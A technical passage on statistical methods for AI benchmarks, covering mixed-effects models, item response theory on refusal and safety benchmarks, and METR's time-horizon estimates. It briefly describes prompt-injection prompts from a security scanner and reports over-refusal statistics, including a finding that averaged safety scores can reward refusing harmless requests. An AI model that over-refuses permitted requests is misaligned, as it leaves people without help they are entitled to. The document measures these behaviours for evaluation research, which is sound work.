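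The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. The equation nests benchmarks within domains and domains within AI models. The mixed-effects model led to the same conclusions as ordinary t-tests, with GPT-4o ahead on one coding and one reasoning benchmark. Each benchmark had 257 to 3,498 questions, so partial pooling had little effect on the estimates. Neither analysis paired the two AI models' answers to the same questions, which would have made the comparison more precise.

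The third example has less data per task. Four models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, with about 10 runs per task. Two of the models, o1 and o3-mini, ran at several levels of reasoning effort. More effort helped o3-mini at every difficulty level, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

### Pass rates piled up at 0 and 1

On most GAIA tasks, the agents either succeeded on every run or failed on every run. A binomial distribution with one success probability for all tasks can't produce this pattern. Model A's results on the refusal test have the same problem:

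| Share of prompts | Passed all 5 runs | Mixed results | Failed all 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's results | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Binomial, 90% chance on every prompt | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| Beta-binomial | 86% | 7% | 7% |
| Normal prompt effects, standard deviation about 10 | 86% | 7% | 7% |

In the beta-binomial model, each prompt has its own pass probability, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters pφ and (1−p)φ, and every run of that prompt passes with that probability. The average pass probability is p, and the correlation between runs of the same prompt is 1/(1+φ). Model A's correlation of 0.8 means that φ = 0.25, which is small enough that most prompts have a pass probability close to 0 or 1.

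Luettgau and colleagues compared beta-binomial and binomial versions of their GAIA equation by estimating how well each would predict new data. The beta-binomial version did better, and they recommend it for agent tests. Both versions had a task effect shared by all four models, but the beta-binomial one added a separate draw for each combination of model, task and reasoning effort. This let it also handle tasks that one model always passes and another always fails. That flexibility may explain why it did better, rather than the pile-up itself, since normal prompt effects with a large enough spread can also produce a pile-up. A normal model-by-task effect might have fitted just as well.

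The choice of distribution matters more for predictions beyond the data. The models in the last two rows of the table fit model A's results about equally well. But for a million runs of each prompt, the beta-binomial version predicts that A would fail about 37% of the prompts at least once, while the version with normal effects predicts about 58%. Five runs per prompt can't show which is right. A developer worried about attackers who retry many times should run each prompt many more times rather than extrapolate from five runs.

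### Finding related prompts without template labels

A tester who uses someone else's benchmark may not know which prompts came from the same template. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, find groups from the text by converting each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouping prompts with similar numbers. The number of groups is unknown, so they give it a prior and average over the plausible values. Their model gives all prompts in a group the same success probability and weights every group equally in the final average.

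They tested the method on four sets of 36 to 64 prompts from Garak, a tool that scans AI models for security weaknesses. Most of the prompts are prompt injections, which are written to make a model ignore its instructions or produce harmful output. Two small open models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, answered each prompt 25 times. Here a 1 means that the attack succeeded. Treating all the prompts as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The grouped version also reduced the average error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73%.

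Grouping similar prompts can change a comparison between models. On prompts seeking control codes that could disrupt other software, the ordinary success rates were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. With grouping, they were 26% and 24%, so the gap shrank from 10 percentage points to 2. This is partly because the two methods estimate different quantities. The ordinary average gives every prompt equal weight, so a large family of similar prompts counts for more than a small one.

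The intervals need careful interpretation. Mamba's narrowed from 22%–40% to 24%–28%, although accounting for related prompts should normally widen an interval. The narrower interval mainly reflects uncertainty about the success rate in each group, which is small after 25 runs per prompt. It includes hardly any uncertainty about which kinds of attack are in the benchmark, so it supports claims only about these attacks. To generalize to new attacks, an analyst could use the groups as template effects in a mixed-effects model. The study's first version, *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling*, more cautiously concluded that accounting for variable outputs can make findings less definite.

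### Too few groups

Estimating how much groups vary with a random effect requires enough groups. Suppose an analyst knows the true log-odds of each group and the groups follow a normal distribution. With 20 templates, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.76 to 1.46 times the estimate. With five, it runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and with two, the upper limit is 32 times the estimate. The first HiBayES example has only two domains, so its data provide almost no information about how performance would vary across other domains.

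Small samples can also make the model hard to fit reliably. *Asymmetrical cross–linguistic semantic activation in Portuguese–English–Chinese trilinguals*, a psychology experiment with 24 words per translation direction, dropped its more detailed random effects because they gave unstable estimates. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, a listening experiment with 18 pieces of music, the estimated variance between pieces was exactly zero. A zero estimate removes differences between pieces from the calculation, so the intervals become as narrow as if the pieces were alike, even though they may not be.

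Długosz and colleagues had similar failures even with 100 templates, so they resampled whole templates 2,000 times, refitted the equation each time and discarded the fits that raised warnings. Their original single fits had found two more significant results than resampling did, one of them from a fit that had failed. Resampling whole templates also allows for the possibility that rewording affects some templates more than others, which their equation does not.

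### Perfect scores and the choice of prior

If a model passes every prompt on every run, a(m) has no finite maximum likelihood estimate. Raising a(m) always makes the results slightly more probable, so the software stops at some large number with an enormous standard error. The same happens if a model has a separate fixed effect for each language and never fails in one of them.

A prior gives a finite answer but also largely determines it, even when the prior might be considered vague. Suppose a model passes all 100 unrelated prompts. With a normal prior on its log-odds that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, the setting that *Quality Without Usefulness* uses for its fixed effects, the most probable log-odds correspond to a failure rate of 1.8%. With a standard deviation of 10, the failure rate is 0.07%, about 25 times lower.

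Priors that suit capability tests can be a poor choice for safety tests. In the HiBayES examples, the prior for overall performance has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the log-odds scale. A pass rate of 99% has log-odds of 4.6, so this prior gives almost no probability to rates that high. With thousands of results, the prior hardly affects the estimate, but with 20 it could make a safe model look much worse than it is.

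Priors on the spread between groups can be just as influential. The first HiBayES example uses a prior under which domains typically differ by about 0.1 in log-odds, but coding and reasoning differed by 1.8. The two estimates stayed apart because the samples were large. With only 20 results per domain and the standard deviation between domains still at 0.1, each domain's estimate would have moved about 95% of the way to the average. Shrinkage this strong could make an AI model that is safe in English but unsafe in another language appear almost equally safe in both.

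Giving each prompt its own flat prior can distort the average failure rate even with many runs per prompt. Llewellyn and colleagues tried this in a test of whether two models write code that relies on non-existent software packages. With 25 runs per prompt, the priors raised the estimated failure rate from 4% to 7% for both models. Their grouped estimate, which uses fewer flat priors, was 5%.

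## How does item response theory separate prompt difficulty from model safety?

Model A passed 90% of the tester's 100 prompts. If another model passed 90% of a different set of harmful requests, the two pass rates would not show which model was safer, because one set might be easier. Analysts who fit a mixed-effects logistic model usually estimate prompt difficulty to average over it. Analysts who use item response theory report each prompt's difficulty as a result, on the same scale as the model's tendency to pass.

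### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. Each model m has an ability θ(m), each prompt i has a difficulty b(i), and

log-odds of p(m,i) = θ(m) − b(i).

In a refusal test, "ability" means a model's tendency to pass. A model whose ability equals the prompt's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is 1 higher than the difficulty, and to 88% if it is 2 higher.

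This is the logistic equation with one effect per model and one per prompt, except that b(i) is the prompt effect with its sign reversed, so harder prompts get higher numbers.

In the Rasch model, the most likely ability is the value at which the expected number of passes equals the observed number. The estimate therefore depends on how many of its prompts a model passed, not which ones. If every model answers every prompt, the Rasch model ranks them exactly as their pass rates do. It is more useful when models have answered different prompts, because a model that passes 90% of hard prompts then gets a higher ability estimate than one that passes 90% of easy prompts.

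### Adding discrimination

Some prompts separate safe models from unsafe ones better than others do. A plain request for a nerve agent recipe may split them cleanly, while the results for an ambiguous question about household chemicals may depend mostly on chance. The two-parameter model gives each prompt a discrimination, a, as well as a difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

(The letter a stood for a model's own term in the mixed-effects equations. Here it belongs to the prompt.)

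With a = 2 and b = 1, a model passes 12% of the time if its ability is 0, 50% if it is 1, and 88% if it is 2. With a = 0.5 and the same difficulty, the chances are 38%, 50% and 62%, so a pass or a failure is much weaker evidence of the model's ability.

The ability estimate now depends on which prompts a model passed, because each pass counts in proportion to the prompt's discrimination, a. For example, suppose two prompts have difficulty 0, one with a = 2 and the other with a = 0.5, and ability has a standard normal prior. A model that passes only the first prompt gets an estimated ability of 0.37, and a model that passes only the second gets −0.37, although both have a pass rate of 50%. This is one way a ranking by ability can differ from a ranking by pass rate.

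### Guessing and slip

In the two-parameter model, the chance of a pass approaches 0% for very weak AI models and 100% for very strong ones. A three-parameter model adds a floor, called the guessing parameter, which is about 25% on a multiple-choice question with four options. A four-parameter model also adds a ceiling below 100%, because even a very able AI model occasionally makes mistakes.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted all of these versions to their eight safety benchmarks and compared them with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes every extra parameter. Adding the guessing parameter improved the AIC on only one benchmark, HarmBench, perhaps because a lenient judge passes some responses whatever the model does. Adding the slip parameter didn't improve it on any benchmark. The version with the slip parameter sometimes fit worse than the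 simpler three-parameter version, which is impossible if the software has found the best values, so there was probably too little data to estimate so many parameters.

### How much information a prompt gives

Suppose the analyst already knows a and b and wants to estimate θ from one result, y. The log-likelihood is y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P). Since P rises with θ at the rate aP(1−P), the slope of the log-likelihood simplifies to a(y − P). At the true ability this slope is 0 on average, and its variance is the Fisher information:

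I(θ) = a² × Var(y) = a²P(1−P).

The information from independent prompts adds up, and the standard error of the ability is

SE = 1/√(I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ).

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to build short tests. Each step adds the prompt that most reduces the total standard error across the paper's models. The formula ignores any prior on ability, so it is an approximation when the analyst uses one.

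The table gives the information from two prompts of difficulty 1:

| Ability | Chance of a pass, a = 2 | Information, a = 2 | Chance of a pass, a = 0.5 | Information, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.42 | 38% | 0.059 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 0.063 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 62% | 0.059 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 82% | 0.037 |

P(1−P) is never more than 1/4, so a prompt's information is at most a²/4. This maximum is 1 for a = 2 and 1/16 for a = 0.5. If two prompts with these values of a are equally difficult, the sharper one gives at most 16 times as much information as the blunter one, and only when the model's ability matches their difficulty. For a model with an ability of 4, the blunter prompt gives nearly four times as much information as the sharper one.

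A prompt that every model passes gives almost no information, because P is close to 1. With a = 1, four prompts that the model has an even chance of passing give a total information of 1. It would take about 1,000 prompts that the model passes 99.9% of the time to give the same total. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed prompts on which all their models got the same result. This is sensible for ranking those models, but the removed prompts should still be included in a pass rate, and a future model might fail them.

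Very safe models have the least certain ability estimates. On 100 prompts with a = 1, the standard error of ability is 0.2 for a model with an even chance of passing each prompt and 1.0 for a model that passes each one 99% of the time. The standard error of the pass rate, by contrast, shrinks as the pass rate approaches 100%. The ability scale, like log-odds, stretches differences between pass rates near 100%, so a large gap in ability between two very safe models may come from a handful of failures.

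### Fitting abilities and prompts together

In practice the analyst knows neither the abilities nor the prompts' parameters, and estimates both from one table. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use marginal maximum likelihood. They assume that abilities follow a standard normal distribution, φ, and average over the unknown ability of each model:

L(m) = ∫ [ Π P^y × (1 − P)^(1−y) ] × φ(θ) dθ,

where the product covers all the prompts. The software chooses a and b by maximising the product of L(m) over all models, then holds them fixed and finds the most probable ability for each model. In the usual mixed-effects analysis, the prompts are random and the AI models fixed. Here it is the other way round.

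The data alone can't determine the scale. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling the abilities and difficulties while halving the discriminations. Assuming that abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 fixes the zero point and the unit. An ability of 1 then means about one standard deviation above the average of the models in that cohort. If the analyst refits everything next year with a safer cohort, the same model will get a lower ability estimate, even if its behaviour hasn't changed.

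Two sets of prompts also need a link before their scales can be compared. Model A could be compared with its rival, which answered separate prompts, if some other models had answered both sets or if the sets shared some prompts. Otherwise the analyst would have to assume that the two groups of models, or the two sets of prompts, were alike on average.

Missing responses cause fewer problems for an item response model than for a pass rate. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a reasoning benchmark from Meta, uses a version of the two-parameter model for scores between 0 and 1. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 lost 2.3% of its responses to technical failures. Counting these as zeros put its average below that of the next setting down, and treating them as missing reversed the order. But treating responses as missing is valid only if the reason they are missing is unrelated to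 what they would have been. If a provider's filter blocks mostly harmful replies, leaving them out makes the underlying model look safer than it is.

### Why dozens of models are too few

Human tests often have thousands of test-takers, but AI evaluations have far more prompts than models, so each prompt's discrimination must be estimated from little data. Even if the analyst knew the abilities of 60 models exactly, the estimate for a prompt of average difficulty with a true discrimination of 1 would have a standard error of about 0.34, giving a 95% interval from 0.3 to 1.7. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 2,800 models.

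The estimate of a can also grow without limit. If every model above a certain ability passes a prompt and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better, so a has no best value. This can happen by chance when failures are rare. If one random model out of 60 fails a prompt, there is a 1 in 60 chance that it is the model with the lowest ability. In a benchmark with 600 such prompts, about ten would seem to separate the models perfectly, and an analyst who picked the most discriminating prompts would pick those ten first.

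Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured the problem with a split-half test. They randomly divided their AI models into two halves and fitted the two-parameter model to each. They then chose the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in the first half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second. Over ten random splits, the top 25 prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, kept an average of 28% of their fitted discrimination. Adding priors that make extreme values less plausible raised the average to 68%. On HarmBench, it rose from 38% to 76%.

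Part of this improvement is automatic, because the same prior pulls both halves towards the same value. A prior strong enough to set every discrimination to 1 would score 100% regardless of the data. These priors were much weaker, since they left most of the parameters about where they were. The remaining loss still matters because peak information is proportional to a², so a prompt that keeps 68% of its discrimination has only 46% of the peak information estimated from the first fit. Without priors, it would have 8%.

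It is also unclear how useful the extra parameter is in cohorts of this size. On all eight benchmarks, a likelihood-ratio test and the AIC both favoured the two-parameter model over the Rasch model. The Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each parameter more heavily, favoured the Rasch model on seven. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the penalty, and point out that the fitted discriminations differ about tenfold within each benchmark. Both results make sense if discriminations differ but about 170 models are too few to estimate each one well.

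Spagliardi and colleagues had even fewer models, between 29 and 82 per benchmark. Their two-parameter fit for SafetyBench estimates 22,870 prompt parameters from 29 models, and they held out 10 of those models when testing shorter versions of the benchmark. Among their six benchmarks, discrimination varied most, in relative terms, on a biology test that also had only 29 models. Some of this variation is probably noise, though they treat such variation as a reason to prefer the two-parameter model.

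### The assumptions and how to check them

A single ability score makes sense only if one dimension explains why some models pass more prompts than others. A test that mixes harmful and harmless requests breaks this assumption, since refusing more raises the pass rate on the harmful ones and lowers it on the harmless ones. One way to check the assumption is parallel analysis, which compares the strength of each dimension in the results with its strength in random data of the same size, and keeps only the dimensions that are stronger in the results. Another is to fit versions with one, two, three or more dimensions to the results of some AI models and see which version best predicts the answers of the rest. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues pooled all eight benchmarks, a single dimension failed both checks. This rules out one safety scale for the whole collection, but it is weaker evidence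 about whether one dimension is enough within each benchmark.

The second assumption is that a model's results on different prompts are independent given its ability. Two variants of the same template may violate this, because a model that fails one is more likely to fail the other than its ability alone would predict. To check, the analyst subtracts the predicted probability from each result and looks for pairs of prompts whose residuals are correlated across models. Ignoring these correlations makes the standard error of the ability estimate too small, as it does for a pass rate. Adding a template effect, as in a mixed-effects model, reduces the problem.

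Finally, the difficulties and discriminations must hold for new models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted the prompt parameters on 75% of their models and tested them on the other 25%, over 20 random splits. This is a mild test because random splits put old and new models in both groups. A split by release date would better match real use, in which an analyst scores next year's model with this year's parameters. The researchers caution that the same prompts may not stay informative for future models. For example, a developer might train a model on the public prompts, which would make them easier for that model alone.

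Person-fit statistics can reveal when a model's results don't fit the estimated prompt parameters. The usual one takes the log-probability of the model's whole pattern of passes and failures, subtracts the value expected at its ability, and divides by the standard deviation. A strongly negative result means the model failed easy prompts and passed hard ones more often than expected. The parameters may not suit that model, or the model may have behaved unusually during the test.

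### Measuring difficulty from outside

All of these methods estimate difficulty from the AI models' own results. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI agents, instead measures how long people take to do each task. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A result of 1 means that the agent succeeded. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human time for a task is normally the geometric mean of the times skilled contractors took in successful attempts. METR estimates the time when it has no reliable measurements.

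If t(i) is the human time for task i, METR's equation is

log-odds of success = β(m) × (ln h(m) − ln t(i)).

The logarithm of human time, ln t, replaces difficulty, and ln h(m) replaces ability. The slope β(m) resembles a discrimination parameter, but it varies by AI model instead of by task. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is called the 50% time horizon. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 71 minutes.

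Unlike the fits above, this method gives results in hours, which readers understand more easily than standard deviations of a cohort. METR can also fit each AI model separately, so adding a new one doesn't change the others' scores. However, the method assumes that human time is a good measure of difficulty for an AI.

The assumption that a task's difficulty depends only on how long it takes people holds only roughly. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if success depended only on human time and runs were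 independent.

Nguyen and Fithian then estimated each task's difficulty from the AI results, as in a Rasch model, and compared it with human time. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than a straight line did, mainly for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

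They also found that their Rasch ability estimates, once rescaled, almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. So although METR's chart is labelled in human time, it may be a better record of ability.

A refusal test has no obvious equivalent of human time. Prompt writers could rate difficulty, but such ratings were a poor guide to it in NIST's study. Any outside measure would need the same comparison with estimated difficulty before anyone relied on it.

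### How wide should METR's error bars be?

METR has revised its task suite twice in 2026. In January, it released version 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a further update in November. This update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Most of the detailed criticism concerns version 1.1.

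METR computes intervals for version 1.1 by resampling families of related tasks, then tasks within families, then attempts, and refitting the curve each time, so the intervals reflect both the choice of tasks and chance in the runs. The intervals are wide for the strongest AI models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model succeeded on most tasks, and tasks it nearly always completes give little information about its horizon. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the interval's upper limit depends on extending the curve beyond the data.

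A few tasks can also change the estimate a lot. When METR (2026) tested its modelling assumptions in March, leaving out the 34 public tasks cut Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few research tasks that reward optimisation, which this model is unusually good at. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post from April 2026, argued that with such intervals METR could not show that a clearly better model's advantage was statistically significant. This is only partly fair, because the models attempt largely the same tasks, so a paired interval for the ratio of their horizons would probably be narrower than METR's separate intervals suggest.

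In another respect, the intervals are too narrow because they treat the human times as exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true time, and 80% of the estimated times within a factor of 4. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty when calculating the horizons and found that their intervals widened by only 14%. Random errors largely cancel across many tasks, but if all the human times were off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

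The direction of any such bias is uncertain. METR's rough correction for noise in the human times would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The growth trend is more robust, since the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis.

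The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded every time on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, which pushes the 50% horizon up and the 80% horizon down. A slip parameter would reduce this effect. METR had also flattened the curves by using a penalty that pulled slopes towards zero. It judged the penalty a mistake and removed it in March 2026, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Of the alternatives METR tried, a single slope for all AI models predicted held-out tasks best. This is in effect a Rasch model with difficulty set by how long each task takes humans.

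The 80% horizon is more disputed. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a two-parameter model that allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but 0.8 minutes when averaged over all tasks of a given length. METR had estimated about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR had overstated 80% horizons roughly tenfold by ignoring the hardest tasks.

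METR staff replied that their curve already averages over easy and hard tasks of each length, because it is fitted to all of them at once. Moss accepted that METR's figure was not the one for tasks of average difficulty, but doubted that it was a true average across difficulties either. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, rather than ten times shorter. The statistician suggested that Moss's analysis had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. More human attempts at the long tasks would help settle the question, since only about 5 of the 30 longest had measured times at that point.

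Horizons at higher success rates cannot yet be estimated reliably. In a January note, METR (2026) calculated that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% broken or wrongly scored. If such faults kept every AI model's score below 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

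## What have item response models found in safety benchmarks?

In 2026, two research groups fitted the two-parameter model to results from widely used safety benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 chat models on eight benchmarks, collecting one response per prompt at temperature zero and scoring it with each benchmark's prescribed judge. They kept 5,067 prompts after removing those that were unusable or uninformative. Some judges failed to return a score for some responses, so the analysis of how the benchmarks relate uses only the 134 models with complete results.

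Spagliardi and colleagues analysed six benchmarks separately, with 29 to 82 models on each. They took the results for four of them from HELM Safety, a public Stanford University leaderboard, and counted a response as a pass only if it got the highest safety rating. They ran the other two, both multiple-choice tests, themselves. One of these, WMDP, tests knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon, so a wrong answer counts as safe and a model can get a high "safety ability" simply by knowing little biology.

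### Is safety one quantity?

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a separate item response model to each benchmark, which gave every AI model eight ability estimates, one per benchmark. They then used factor analysis to look for a smaller number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among these estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the estimates, two explained 69%, and three 77%.

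| Factor | Benchmarks | What earns a pass | Type of judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Large language model |
| Refusal strictness, reversed | OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Large language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | True statements; refusing harmful requests | Smaller trained scoring model |
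| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Refusing harmful requests; handling sensitive health requests | Search for set phrases |

Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so the two benchmarks largely measure the same thing. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77), so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (0.01), while contextual harm was moderately related to it (0.65).

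The factor names seem to fit some benchmarks poorly. Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests but falls under truthfulness, and AdvBench's blunt harmful requests fall under contextual harm. Each factor also coincides with one type of judge, so some of the pattern may come from how the benchmarks score responses. Rescoring all the responses to harmful requests with a single judge would help test this.

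The number of factors is uncertain too. A standard index of fit was 0.97 for three factors and 0.88 for two, with 0.95 as the usual threshold. But one version of parallel analysis gave three factors and another gave two, and when the researchers fitted all the prompts together, the Bayesian information criterion was best for two dimensions. They regard "at least two" as the robust conclusion.

Correlations like these can be misleading with few models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared benchmarks for AI agents. With seven models, they found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising harmless agent behaviour as harmless and declining to carry out harmful tasks, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

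The evidence for the trade-off with OR-Bench-Hard is stronger. If the 134 models were independent, the 95% interval for a correlation of −0.67 would be −0.75 to −0.56. Even if related models were so similar that the 134 gave only as much information as 30 independent ones, the interval would be −0.83 to −0.41. But a correlation across models doesn't show that a developer must accept more of one kind of error to reduce the other. In Anthropic's own tests on its consumer site, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 responded appropriately to more than 99% of the harmful requests and more than 99% of the benign ones.

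The benchmarks in both item response studies test single replies. For agents, there is even less sign of one general safety ability. Wang and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.22 between the benchmark scores they compared, but a correlation of 0.72 between declining harmful agent tasks and resisting jailbreaks in chat, after adjusting the latter figure for the models' general knowledge. Both of these tests measure compliance with harmful requests, and the 95% interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97).

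### What happens to an averaged safety score

Five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard directly penalises refusing harmless ones. Suppose a developer makes a model 10 percentage points more likely to refuse any request. The model gains 10 points on each of the five and loses 10 on OR-Bench-Hard. If the other two scores stay the same, its average across the eight benchmarks rises by 5 points, although it is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

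An average that rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is also harder to estimate from a short test. With 25 prompts chosen for each model, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reproduced the ranking of models by average score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing harmless requests raised the score, the correlation rose to 0.96.

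The reversed average is a more coherent measure of strictness but a bad measure of quality, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. An evaluator who needs a single number should instead decide how many harmless requests it is worth refusing to prevent one harmful answer, and publish that weight.

### Does HarmBench measure one thing?

A single benchmark can also mix several tendencies. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HarmBench using 81 models' results from a later release of the HELM Safety leaderboard than the one Spagliardi and colleagues used. About half of the 398 prompts they analysed are direct requests, a quarter embed the request in a longer text, and a quarter ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text.

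The researchers hid a fifth of the results and compared how well statistical models predicted them. The best model with a single ability gave the hidden results an average probability of 72% (geometric mean). A model with a separate ability for each of the three prompt types gave them 77%. Copyright prompts differed most from the others, probably because reproducing a text depends on whether the AI model memorised it as well as on whether it refuses. When the researchers left out the copyright prompts, using separate abilities for direct and embedded requests raised the average probability by only about one percentage point, though the improvement appeared in all five random splits of the data.

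These differences affect comparisons between developers. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall ability, 13 prompts were significantly easier for one developer's models than for the other's. When Stewart and colleagues matched the models on ability within each type of prompt, only one such prompt remained. However, they estimated ability from the same prompts they were testing, so the matching could have hidden real differences between the developers.

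Other evidence suggests that refusing harmful requests is close to one-dimensional. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 model configurations on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in ten languages. The strongest dimension was 7.4 times as strong as the next, well above the ratio of 3 they required to use a single ability. On XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, the ratio was 3.3, which they call borderline. They describe safety as primarily unidimensional, but neither benchmark tested over-refusal or truthfulness. A single ability may therefore summarize refusals on MultiJail reasonably well but not safety as a whole, which is compatible with Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' three factors.

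### Do abilities separate models near the ceiling?

Anthropic Red Team is a set of 1,000 prompts from conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies. Spagliardi and colleagues analysed 77 models on it. Of these, 67 had pass rates above 95%, but their abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. They conclude that ability distinguishes between models whose pass rates are all near 100%.

The models at the two ends of this range can be told apart by their pass rates, without item response theory. The paper gives pass rates of 95.7% and 99.9% as an example of a gap of nearly five units of ability. On 1,000 prompts, that is 43 failures against one, and the Wilson intervals, 94.3% to 96.8% and 99.4% to almost 100%, do not overlap.

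Models closer together are a harder case, because prompts that a model almost always passes give little information. The study's ability estimates use a standard normal prior, which adds 1 to the information from the prompts. The most probable ability satisfies

θ = Σ a(y − P),

where the sum covers all the prompts. If every prompt had a discrimination of 1, the right-hand side would be the number of failures that the fitted curves predict minus the number that occurred. An ability of 6.06 with one actual failure would then mean about seven predicted failures. Those seven contribute about 7 to the information, the prior contributes 1, and the standard error is 1/√8 = 0.35. For the model with 43 failures it is about 0.15.

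Under the same assumption, one more failure would lower the top model's ability by about 0.12. Models with one and three failures would therefore differ by about 0.25, which is less than one standard error. These figures are rough because real discriminations vary, but converting responses to abilities adds no evidence. Ranking models by ability also gave nearly the same order as ranking them by pass rate, with a correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. When two models have the same number of failures, their abilities differ only because they failed different prompts, and the weights of those prompts are estimated from the few failures in the cohort.

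The size of the gap also depends on the prior. Under a standard normal distribution, about 9 of the 77 models should have abilities above 1.19, but at least 67 did. A unit of ability here is therefore not one standard deviation of the cohort, and a wider prior would have put the top models even further away. The extra resolution could be tested directly by dividing the prompts into random halves and checking whether abilities from one half predict the order of the top 67 models in the other half better than pass rates do.

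Stewart and colleagues judged the Anthropic Red Team benchmark too saturated to analyze prompt by prompt, since almost every model in their cohort passed almost every prompt.

### Replacing a benchmark with a few prompts

An adaptive test chooses the next prompt based on the model's earlier results. It starts with an estimated ability of 0, gives the most informative prompt for that ability, updates the estimate after the response, and repeats. Suppose the first prompt has difficulty 0 and discrimination 2. With a standard normal prior, a pass raises the estimated ability to 0.52. The next prompt might have difficulty 0.52 and the same discrimination. A second pass would raise the estimate to 0.91, and a failure would lower it to 0.17. A fixed short test, which gives every model the same informative prompts, is simpler to run and publish.

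Spagliardi and colleagues looked for the shortest adaptive test whose ability estimates ranked 10 held-out models much as the full benchmark's pass rates did, with a target rank correlation of 0.90. The last column gives the result for the better of two methods that used random prompts.

| Benchmark | All prompts | Adaptive test | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
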